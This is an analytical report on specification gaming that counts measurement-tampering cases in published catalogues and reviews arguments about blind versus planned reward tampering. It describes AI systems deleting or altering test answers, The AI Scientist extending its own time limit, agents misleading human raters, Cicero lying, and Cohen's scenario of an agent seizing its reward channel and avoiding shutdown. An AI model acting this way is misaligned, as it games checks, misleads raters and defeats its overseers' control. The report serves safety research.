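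The same defence failed against the program that rewrote the locked cache code. Poudel and colleagues scored promising candidates a second time on held-out examples, and the program scored 96.1 on the first stage and 95.6 on the second. It kept the whole cache, which works equally well on any document, so fresh examples could not expose the exploit. A second test helps against this kind of exploit only if it measures something else, such as memory use.

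## What share of the catalogued cases is measurement tampering?

Under the strict definition, measurement tampering accounts for 3 of the 62 entries in one copy of Krakovna's list, or about 5 percent. Adding cases of misled instruments raises the count to 12, about 19 percent. Treating every simulator error as a false measurement would raise it to 33, more than half. None of the catalogues sorts its cases this way, so these counts are this report's own.

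### How researchers filled the catalogues

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, which first appeared in 2018 and was formally published in 2020. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so most of the accounts are first-hand. The paper doesn't describe the other 58 submissions, some of which may have involved tampering.

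The paper sorts its anecdotes into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, exploited bugs, results that exceeded expectations, and convergence with biology. Only the first two groups are mainly about exploits. The others include organisms that evolved a step counter to stop at the end of a trail, and a table with an evolved design that someone built and used for nearly two decades.

Krakovna began her list in 2018 by merging several existing lists. The post that announced it, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Anyone can propose an entry through an online form, so the list is broader than the published collections. It is also less even in quality, since its sources include journal articles, videos, a bug report, a social-media post and a forum comment.

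The copy counted here is titled *Specification Gaming Examples* and is stored in a public code repository. It credits 14 of its 62 entries to Lehman and colleagues and another 10, wholly or partly, to a list by the writer Gwern Branwen. Just over half the entries are dated 2017 to 2019, and only one is later, from 2021.

For their 2026 collection, Dharna and colleagues posted a call on social media and in their own networks, and approached researchers they thought might have a story. In the call, they asked for surprising behaviour, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and gave hacking a reward function as an example. Of the paper's 26 anecdotes, 10 come from the public record and 16 are new.

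A "new" case here is a new account, but not necessarily of a new event. One of the 16 concerns CycleGAN, a pair of image-translating networks that had to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. The networks hid the details of each photograph in faint patterns on the map, then used them to rebuild the photograph. A 2017 paper had described this behaviour, and it was on Krakovna's list long before 2026.

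Dharna and colleagues also left out most staged tests of whether a system would manipulate or coerce people. None of the three catalogues includes the tomato garden or the movable reward blocks, where researchers deliberately gave the agent access to the measuring instrument.

The catalogues overlap considerably. Krakovna's list shares at least 17 entries with the 2018 collection: the 14 it credits to that paper, the two Q\*bert exploits and Thompson's tone detector. It shares six with the 2026 collection:

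- the CoastRunners boat
- the grasping hand
- CycleGAN
- hide-and-seek
- the controller trained inside a model of Doom
- the evolved radio

The two published collections share no main anecdote, although Dharna and colleagues briefly retell the one about organisms that stopped replicating during a test. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers, and Victoria Krakovna co-wrote the later one. The three catalogues are therefore not independent samples of what researchers have seen.

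### A count of the 62 entries

The table starts with the strict definition and adds one kind of case at a time. Its last column leaves out ten entries that involve neither evolution nor reinforcement learning in a simulated world.

| What counts as a corrupted measurement | Entries added | Total of 62 | Total of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement tampering | GenProg's deleted files, Eurisko's false credit, the players that crashed a strategy game | 3 (5%) | 2 (4%) |
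| Also misled instruments | The grasping hand, the goal classifier, four Atari reward models, the organisms that stopped replicating, the evolved radio, R2D3's wall sensor | 12 (19%) | 11 (21%) |
| Also simulators and learned models used as instruments | The aircraft brake, the carbon atoms, the model of Doom, planners that exploit learned models | 16 (26%) | 15 (29%) |
| Also every other simulator exploit | 17 entries, including the twitching swimmers and Q\*bert | 33 (53%) | 30 (58%) |

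Of the 29 entries outside the table, 27 are proxy gaming, the largest group. In one, a simulated pancake-making robot threw the pancake as high as possible to keep it off the ground longer.

The other two entries don't fit any of the four terms. Thompson's tone detector did its task, so there was no exploit. The second is a language model that produced obscene text after a programming change reversed the sign of its reward. That score was wrong, but the researchers' bug had corrupted it before the model learned anything.

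The share rises so steeply because only three entries are tampering, while simulator exploits and proxy gaming are common. Widening the definition to include either of those larger groups changes the share far more than reclassifying a few doubtful cases.

Some placements rest on better evidence than others. People who worked on the GenProg, radio and grasping hand cases have given fuller accounts of them. The placements of the goal classifier, the crashing players and the planners rest mainly on the list's short descriptions. The entry on planners describes a general tendency of planners that use learned models, not a single incident.

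The list's wording is also unreliable in places. Eurisko's self-crediting rule appears as a "game-playing agent". Another entry describes neural networks that ignored the features of mushroom images, whereas Lehman and colleagues describe agents that learned which objects to eat. Neither difference changes a case's category, but a count based only on the descriptions could easily be wrong.

### Which entries could move

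R2D3's wall sensor is the most borderline case under the strict definition. If leaving the sensor stuck on counts as changing it, there are 4 tampering entries, about 6 percent of the catalogued cases. Either way, tampering and misled instruments together account for 12 entries.

The entry on players that crashed a strategy game could move the other way, out of the tampering category. It resembles another entry, in which a program called PlayFun paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose. Both pausing and crashing stop a loss from being recorded, but pausing is an ordinary control that left the game working as designed, while a crash breaks it. Someone who sees the crash as just another bug in the game would call it a simulator exploit, leaving 2 tampering entries, about 3 percent.

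Two entries in the simulator groups are arguably tampering too. The vibrating soft robots lost cubes and so lengthened the simulator's time step, and the controller in the model of Doom influenced the model's internal state. Counting these two and the wall sensor would bring the total to 6 tampering entries, about 10 percent. The strict share does not seem to go much higher under any reasonable reading of the definition.

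The total that includes misled instruments is less stable. Classifying the evolved radio as proxy gaming would lower it to 11. Four other entries could raise it, because someone could argue that in each of them a good score was misleading evidence of the skill the designers wanted. These are GenProg's empty list, the timing attack, the robot vacuum cleaner and the mushroom experiment. In the mushroom experiment, food and poison always alternated, so networks could choose correctly by reversing the result of their last choice, using almost no information about the object in front of them.

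Reclassifying all four as measurement tampering would bring the total to 16, or 26 percent, before adding any simulators. But the same argument would also apply to the boat that circled for points and to almost every other case of proxy gaming. The count therefore uses the most immediate quantity that each device registers, and by that standard all four readings were correct.

The timing attack rests on a forum comment. Removing it would leave 61 entries, and the strict share would still be about 5 percent.

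The Half Cheetah entry, which involves a simulated running robot, is the hardest of the simulator errors to classify. An algorithm exploited a reward for forward speed until a number in the simulator overflowed. If the recorded speed was false even within the simulation, the entry belongs with the aircraft brake, and the total in the table's third row becomes 17, about 27 percent. The list records only that the exploit resulted in an overflow, and nobody was using the Half Cheetah to predict a real machine's speed, so it counts here as an ordinary simulator exploit.

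The soft robots raise a similar question, because the researchers were partly interested in buildable robots. Counting both the soft robots and the Half Cheetah as false predictions would bring the total to 18, or 29 percent.

The shares also depend on what counts as one case. Three of the four Atari reward models come from a single paper, but the list has a separate entry for each game. The hide-and-seek entry, however, combines four different exploits. Merging entries with the same listed source and category would leave 56 entries. Tampering would still make up about 5 percent, while tampering and misled instruments together would fall from 19 percent to 16.

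### Leaving out other kinds of system

Ten of the 62 entries are outside evolutionary computation and simulated reinforcement learning. Two are about Eurisko, three are about PlayFun, and there is one each about CycleGAN, the language model with the reversed reward, the robot vacuum cleaner, a physical line-following robot and the video game Elite Dangerous. In Elite Dangerous, computer-controlled ships acquired excessively powerful weapons, apparently through a networking fault rather than learning.

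Without these ten, the only tampering entries are GenProg's deleted files and the crashing players. Eurisko is the most debatable exclusion, because it favoured rules according to their value. Keeping both of its entries would give 3 tampering cases out of 54, or about 6 percent.

The other shares rise slightly, mainly because six of the excluded entries are proxy gaming. Restricting the list to the kinds of search this report covers therefore makes little difference to the result.

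### The same test on the published collections

The other catalogues include successes as well as exploits, so they need a second denominator that counts only the exploits. Lehman and colleagues describe roughly 20 separate anecdotes in their groups on fitness functions and bugs. About 20 of Dharna and colleagues' anecdotes involve a system getting around a score, a rule or a safeguard. The others include AlphaGo's victory at Go and the design of a quantum optics experiment.

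| Catalogue | Cases | Tampering | Also misled instruments | Also simulators used as instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna's list | 62 | 3 (5%) | 12 (19%) | 16 (26%) |
| Lehman and colleagues, all | 32 | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 4 (13%) |
| Lehman and colleagues, exploits | about 20 | 1 (5%) | 2 (10%) | 4 (20%) |
| Dharna and colleagues, all | 26 | 1 (4%) | 8 (31%) | 9 (35%) |
| Dharna and colleagues, exploits | about 20 | 1 (5%) | 8 (40%) | 9 (45%) |

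In the 2018 collection, GenProg's deleted files are the tampering case, and the organisms that stopped replicating misled an unchanged test. The aircraft brake and the carbon atoms make up the rest. Another story is better described as proxy gaming than as false measurement. An algorithm that inferred underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions found arrangements that scored very well on a standard measure of how the waves lined up, but an expert dismissed them as geologically absurd. The waves apparently did line up as the score indicated, but that wasn't enough to make the geology believable.

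The tampering case in the 2026 collection comes from FunSearch, an LLM-driven evolutionary search built at Google DeepMind. Alex Novikov, one of its researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search had found where the correct answer was stored in memory, then changed that memory to make the answer easier to match. This closely resembles GenProg's deletion, since both searches altered the reference used to check their output. Novikov doesn't give the program, the score or the number of times it happened.

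Dharna and colleagues put this case in their chapter on scientific discovery because FunSearch also found new solutions to a mathematical problem. A count limited to their chapter on reward hacking would include no cases of tampering.

Their account of The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to do machine-learning research, describes a case that comes close to tampering. When its experiments ran past a two-hour limit, the system edited its code to extend the limit to four hours. This loosened a constraint, but it isn't counted as tampering because a time limit doesn't measure the quality of the research. Counting it would give 2 cases out of 26, about 8 percent.

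Seven anecdotes in the 2026 collection involve misled instruments. Two of them, the grasping hand and the evolved radio, are also on Krakovna's list. Three others are the phantom crafting tables in Minecraft, the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack, and the adversary that distorted a comparison between two agents. In the last two, a trained model acted as judge. Rainbow Teaming fooled its evaluator, and a language model that labelled programming puzzles by the skills they required copied false claims from comments that another model had put in the code.

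Two further anecdotes are close to this group. In one, a language model trained to write positive text steered every story towards a wedding party, because a reward model gave weddings very high scores. In the other, an agent rewarded for seeing new screens in Pokémon stayed to watch moving water and flowers. Both are proxy gaming, since weddings are cheerful and the screens kept changing.

Deception counts as measurement tampering only if the deceived party is part of the evaluation chain. In the 2018 collection, some robots evolved to shine a blue light at poison after their competitors had learned to treat blue as a sign of food. In the 2026 collection, Cicero, a program that played the negotiation game Diplomacy, ignored an ally's messages and later claimed to have missed them. The robots and Cicero misled other players, but the results still correctly reflected the food, the poison and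 the positions on the board.

The share of cases with misled instruments is larger in the 2026 collection, perhaps partly because of its call for stories about reward hacking. Another possible reason is a change in how researchers score their systems, since trained judges rarely appear in the older anecdotes. The collection is too small to separate these explanations.

The three catalogues contain only four different tampering cases, because GenProg's deleted files appear in two of them. A few additions could therefore change the strict share considerably. Krakovna kept her list open, and according to a comment under the Alignment Forum version of *Specification gaming examples in AI*, it received a number of new submissions after it attracted attention. The current version therefore isn't limited to the 62 entries in the copy, which stops in 2021 and so misses nearly all the exploits found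 in LLM-driven evolutionary search. If the list gained 20 entries and 5 of them were tampering, the share would double to 8 out of 82, or about 10 percent.

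## What does that share say about search without foresight?

The three tampering cases among the 62 entries show that a search can corrupt its own measurement when nobody designed it to, but they are almost no help in estimating how often a search will do so when it has the chance. That estimate would require knowing how many experiments put an instrument within reach of the candidates and how many of those ended in tampering, and none of the catalogues records these numbers.

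### How 4 percent can stand for 80 percent or 5

Imagine two laboratories that each run 100 experiments and each see tampering in 4 of them.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 100 | 100 |
| Experiments with the instrument within reach | 5 | 80 |
| Experiments with tampering | 4 | 4 |
| Share of all experiments | 4% | 4% |
| Rate where the instrument was within reach | 80% | 5% |

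The share is the product of two quantities:

share = fraction of experiments with access × rate of tampering given access

The share is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 for laboratory A and 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 for laboratory B. If both laboratories exposed the instrument in all 100 experiments and the rates stayed the same, A would see 80 cases and B would see 5.

Nobody knows which laboratory the published record resembles. Most entries in Krakovna's list come from simulators, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent in a sandboxed simulator cannot affect its own task specification. This suggests that the record is closer to laboratory A. REALab's standard agent tampered with its reward blocks in 78 percent of episodes, which suggests the same, although the designers had put the blocks where agents would find them.

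Tampering's share of a catalogue is even less like a rate, because the denominator is the number of reported exploits, not the number of experiments. Suppose a laboratory sees 4 cases of tampering and 76 other exploits in one year, so tampering makes up 5 percent. The next year it designs its rewards more carefully and sees 4 cases of tampering again, but only 16 other exploits. Tampering now makes up 20 percent, though it is no more common than before. In the real catalogues, tampering's share is small partly because proxy gaming is so frequent. Lehman and colleagues judge that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common surprise in their field.

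Each entry also counts once, so a run that tried 50 candidates has the same weight as one that tried 50 million.

### Which cases reach a catalogue

Many exploits go unreported. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers tend to see them as obstacles, so they fix the bug, adjust the experiment and move on. Papers usually report only the final successful experiments, and reviewers often punish authors who depart from this convention.

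Researchers can fail to recognise even a useful surprise. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was studying simulated organisms that had kept genes for making a shared resource, although making it reduced their fitness and most populations had lost the genes. He found that the surviving genes overlapped with essential ones, so mutations could rarely remove them without also destroying the essential genes. He thought this was probably an uninteresting quirk of the software until colleagues at a laboratory meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature.

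Tampering could well be over-represented among the collected cases, because amusing cases were more likely to be retold. Researchers shared these stories by word of mouth and used them as comic relief in talks long before anyone collected them. A program that deletes the answers to its own test makes a better story than one that slightly disturbs a sensor's calibration.

Undetected tampering biases the share in the opposite direction. Researchers investigated the best-known exploits because something looked wrong. Broken programs received perfect scores, replication rates rose when they should have stayed flat, and software for braking aircraft became nearly perfect almost at once. A candidate that gained 3 percent by tampering would have looked like ordinary progress. The catalogues therefore contain mostly obvious cases, and nobody knows how many subtle ones are missing.

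There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel. Let w be how many times more likely a tampering case is to reach Krakovna's list than any other exploit. With 3 tampering entries and 59 others, the true ratio of tampering to everything else would be

3 / (59w)

If tampering stories are twice as likely as others to be included, w is 2 and the true share is about 2.5 percent. If tampering is so hard to notice that these stories are only a fifth as likely to be included, w is 0.2 and the true share is about 20 percent. Both values of w are plausible guesses.

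Catalogues of anecdotes omit uneventful runs, because a team whose robot learned to walk as intended has nothing to report. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their experiments surprise them, and even measuring physiological signs of surprise as they work. This would give a better idea of how common surprises are, but it would still miss tampering that nobody noticed.

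Both published collections nonetheless contain conclusions about frequency. Lehman and colleagues write that the diversity of their anecdotes highlights "how common and widespread such surprising results are in practice", and Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Diverse anecdotes show similar things happening in many kinds of system, which is good evidence that surprising results are widespread but much weaker evidence that they are common.

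### What a blind search needs

The cases themselves are more informative than their share, because they show what has to be in place before selection without foresight can find an exploit and keep it. There seem to be four conditions:

- **Access.** The instrument or the scoring process must be within reach.
- **A graded path or a short jump.** Either each stage of the exploit raises the score a little, or the whole exploit is short enough to turn up by chance.
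- **Enough trials.** The search must try enough candidates for the unlikely action to occur.
- **An advantage over rivals.** The tamperer must score better than the candidates it competes with.

A simple estimate shows how path length and trials interact. Suppose an agent chooses at random among ten actions at every step, and tampering requires one exact sequence of n actions. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is (1/10)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

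1 − (1 − 10⁻ⁿ)ᴺ

Partial reward changes the calculation. If the search receives some reward after every k correct actions and reliably keeps what it has found so far, it has to solve n/k short problems in turn, each of which takes about 10ᵏ attempts. The average total is then

(n/k) × 10ᵏ

| Actions needed | Chance of success in a million attempts, no partial reward | Average attempts, no partial reward | Average attempts, reward after every third action | Average attempts, reward after every action |
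|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | almost 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 6 | 63% | 1 million | 2,000 | 60 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 1 billion | 3,000 | 90 |
| 12 | 0.0001% | 1 trillion | 4,000 | 120 |

Without partial reward, ten times as many attempts let the search find a sequence only one action longer. If some steps along the way are rewarded, the total length hardly matters, and the difficulty depends on the longest stretch of actions without any reward.

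Researchers often supply the partial reward themselves, as Bird and Layzell did when they rewarded amplitude. That reward could lead evolution to the radios as well as to real oscillators.

Real searches differ from this estimate in several ways, most of which make exploits easier to find. Many sequences may work, and a partly trained agent does not act at random. Parts that evolved for one purpose can also be nearly right for another. Bird and Layzell give the example of the small bones that carry sound through the mammalian ear, whose counterpart in fish was once part of the gills and later propped up the jaw. These structures were useful at each stage, even before they served hearing. An exploit can likewise start as behavior that is rewarded for some unrelated reason.

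Selection can sometimes get past steps that lower the score. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Lenski's team in which digital organisms could evolve to test whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. About half the populations evolved this function, with programs of 17 to 43 instructions. In several of them the line of descent included harmful mutations, and in two cases a mutation halved the organism's fitness before a later one completed the function. The helpful mutation usually has to come soon, because a line that reproduces at half the normal rate will have only about 3 percent as many descendants as an unaffected line after five generations.

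GenProg's deletion of the answer files did not meet the fourth condition, because every rival program got a perfect score too. In reinforcement learning, the rivals are the other actions the agent might have taken. If an agent permanently broke its instrument and received the maximum reward from then on, high reward would follow every later action, and the algorithm would have little basis for strengthening the action that broke the instrument.

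### Is blind selection enough for dangerous tampering?

The argument that search without foresight is enough to find exploits combines claims from several authors, none of whom makes the full argument. Lehman and colleagues claim that no intention is necessary. They note that evolution lacks foresight, yet find that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for it than doing the task. They recommend careful supervision for safety-critical uses and advise researchers to look for exploits as an adversary would.

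Others argue that exposure to such exploits will grow. Bird and Layzell concluded from their circuits that unconstrained evolution in hardware "will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour". Krakovna and colleagues add that every task specification exists somewhere physical, whether as a reward function on a computer or as preferences in someone's head. They imagine a traffic-optimising system that might exploit a security hole in the routing software, or nudge users towards destinations that are easier to reach so that their preferences become easier to satisfy.

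The nudging would not require a clever system. Suppose the system tries small changes to its suggestions on different groups of drivers and keeps whatever gets higher ratings. A version that slightly favours nearby destinations gets slightly better ratings, because people reach them on time. Selection keeps that version, and later one that favours nearby destinations more strongly. All four conditions hold: the system can influence drivers' preferences, every small nudge raises ratings, traffic provides millions of trials, and the version that does the nudging gets the higher ratings.

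Blind selection can also build elaborate behaviour when each stage gives an advantage. In 1990 Tom Ray released self-copying programs into a simulated computer called Tierra, expecting to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything interesting happened. According to Lehman and colleagues, a complex ecology appeared the first time the system ran without crashing. Short programs evolved that copied themselves by running their neighbours' code. Other programs became immune to these parasites, the parasites got around the immunity, and hyper-parasites evolved that took over the parasites' processors. A researcher who fixes an evaluator one loophole at a time may set up a similar contest, as Ofria did when his digital organisms got past a second version of his test.

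The opposing argument is that the known cases are short and local, and that people mostly caught them. Deleting some files or crashing a game takes very few steps. Anything more elaborate needs either stages that each score well or a lucky accident, and the table shows how quickly the odds of such an accident fall. Lehman and colleagues also report that when researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, evolution turned mutation off entirely, because most mutations do harm in the short run. This ruined the organisms' ability to adapt later. Selection this short-sighted will not sustain a long preparation that brings no immediate gain, even if it would lead to a large reward.

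In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that the theorems guaranteeing an agent will find the policy with the highest reward assume that it explores thoroughly. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a large reward for tampering may exist without the agent ever finding it. The conference version of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) similarly defines optimisation of a proxy as a search that tends to move towards higher scores but need not reach even a local maximum.

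Of the three observations about known cases, the weakest is that they were mostly caught, because a catalogue can contain only cases that somebody caught. The observation that they are short is well supported. Camera Dropbox comes closest to being an exception, because its agents learned a sequence whose first moves earned no reward, but the grid was small enough that they could plausibly have found the sequence by chance.

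Short tampering can still be dangerous. Deleting a file takes the same few instructions whether it holds test answers or hospital records, so the harm depends on what someone has left exposed. Blind selection can therefore find short tampering with serious consequences, and longer tampering if every stage is rewarded. Little evidence suggests that it can find a long scheme that is rewarded only at the end. If disabling an alarm, altering a record and restoring the alarm took four exact actions each, the random agent in the table would need about a trillion attempts.

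### Tampering that an agent plans

A capable model could avoid those attempts by working out the scheme in advance. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues ask when an agent has an "instrumental goal" to tamper, meaning that tampering would help it achieve its other goals. A candidate in a blind search doesn't need such a goal, since it only has to tamper once by accident and score well.

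Turner's essay is mainly about planned tampering. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and he argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce one. He says reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than giving the agent a desire for reward. If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later understands what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, because it has no history of acting for the button's sake.

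Turner then considers a robot that bumps into the button early in training, and proposes keeping the button away until the robot can understand the effect of pressing it. He thereby concedes that tampering can begin blindly. If the instrument is within reach and the agent touches it by accident, reinforcement can teach the agent to do it again. The standard REALab agent, which ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks, comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, since the definition requires no explicit idea of reward. This doesn't refute him, because the blocks were within reach from the start of training, which is the situation he advises against.

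Several researchers disputed the argument in comments under the essay. Paul Christiano replied that limited exploration would not plausibly teach an agent to value the task over the reward unless the two matched perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes thought that if the two match closely in the agent's early experience, it may come to want the task, the reward or both, and that an agent that wants the task may later avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Richard Ngo agreed with much of the essay but thought Turner had stated the argument far too strongly.

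Turner later limited the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world. He now also thinks reward-seeking is more likely in language models than he believed in 2022, because they learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument, starting with a magic box that accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen is consistent both with reward being the number on the box and with reward being the number the camera sees. The agent could test this by holding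 a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and it would learn that its reward matches what the camera sees.

The conclusion is that such an agent would probably try to take permanent control of the camera and stop anyone from interfering. It depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
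3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers want.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. Its range of actions is wide enough to make taking control possible.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, whenever winning is possible.

Cohen gives examples where the assumptions fail. A chess program has no reason to model itself as running on a computer whose reward signal someone could alter, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler explanation. An agent that maximizes only its next few rewards would lose too much of them by running the experiment.

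The argument's first two assumptions exclude selection without foresight, so the catalogued cases are hardly evidence for or against it. GenProg's programs, for example, formed no hypotheses about where their scores came from.

Turner and Cohen disagree most clearly about evolution. Turner argues that natural selection favoured genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue fitness for its own sake, so selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward. In the interview, Cohen replies that evolution is slow and has to test every change on real organisms. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted human behaviour to them. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy on imagined cases, including ones that have never occurred. Cohen also doubts that any system could maximise reward far better than people do without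 in some sense trying to.

As he notes in his reply, the table's estimate would be irrelevant for an agent that can try sequences in an accurate model. Such an agent doesn't need real accidents, and may need only computing time to find a twelve-step scheme. If the model is faulty, though, the plan may fail at the first real step.

Foresight could also make tampering rarer. In an interview, Cohen doubted that the argument would apply to agents that are only somewhat advanced. An agent that did anything suspicious without being able to take control would be shut off, and so would collect less long-term reward. This deters only agents that can anticipate being shut off. GenProg's file-deleting candidate did not account for the researchers who would read its code, and they caught it. Blind tampering should therefore be clumsy and fairly easy to notice, while planned tampering should be rarer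 but better hidden, which makes a catalogue of noticed cases a particularly poor guide to planned tampering.

### When the instrument is a person

Human raters meet the four conditions for discovery unusually well. They judge the agent's output, so it always reaches them, and the agent never needs special access to mislead them. Behaviour that misleads them into giving a higher rating is rewarded. When a reward model learns from their choices, a limited number of judgements can guide a very large number of training steps.

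The path can also be gradual, because people respond to partial impressions. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 52 percent of the time. No single rater would notice a bias that small, but in 10,000 comparisons the wrong answers would win about 5,200 times. If raters had no preference, the number of wins would typically vary by only about 50 either side of 5,000, so the extra 200 wins would be a clear signal for a reward model to learn. Training could then favour slightly more confident and less accurate answers, even if the agent had no representation of the raters.

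The grasping hand is the clearest catalogued case of an agent misleading human raters, and it fits this pattern. Moving the hand in front of the object took only a small change in behavior, and raters more often chose clips that looked more like a grasp.

Planned deception of raters would be different from what the hand did. In the discussion under Turner's essay, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that an agent trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will make the person give the highest reward. Whenever that action differs from doing the task well, training rewards the agent for this reasoning. The agent can improve gradually here too, but it learns a general skill of predicting the rater, whereas the hand learned a single trick. Cohen says an assistant rewarded for statements that seem true to its operator might manipulate the operator into rewarding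 false ones, though he thinks the damage would be limited if the assistant cared only about the reward it received before the operator left.

A change in how people judge would affect the two kinds of deception differently. After OpenAI's researchers added lines to make depth visible in the scene, the hand's trick stopped earning approval, and the agent could have found a new one only through more trial and error. A model that reasons about its raters might notice the lines and choose a different trick on its first attempt.
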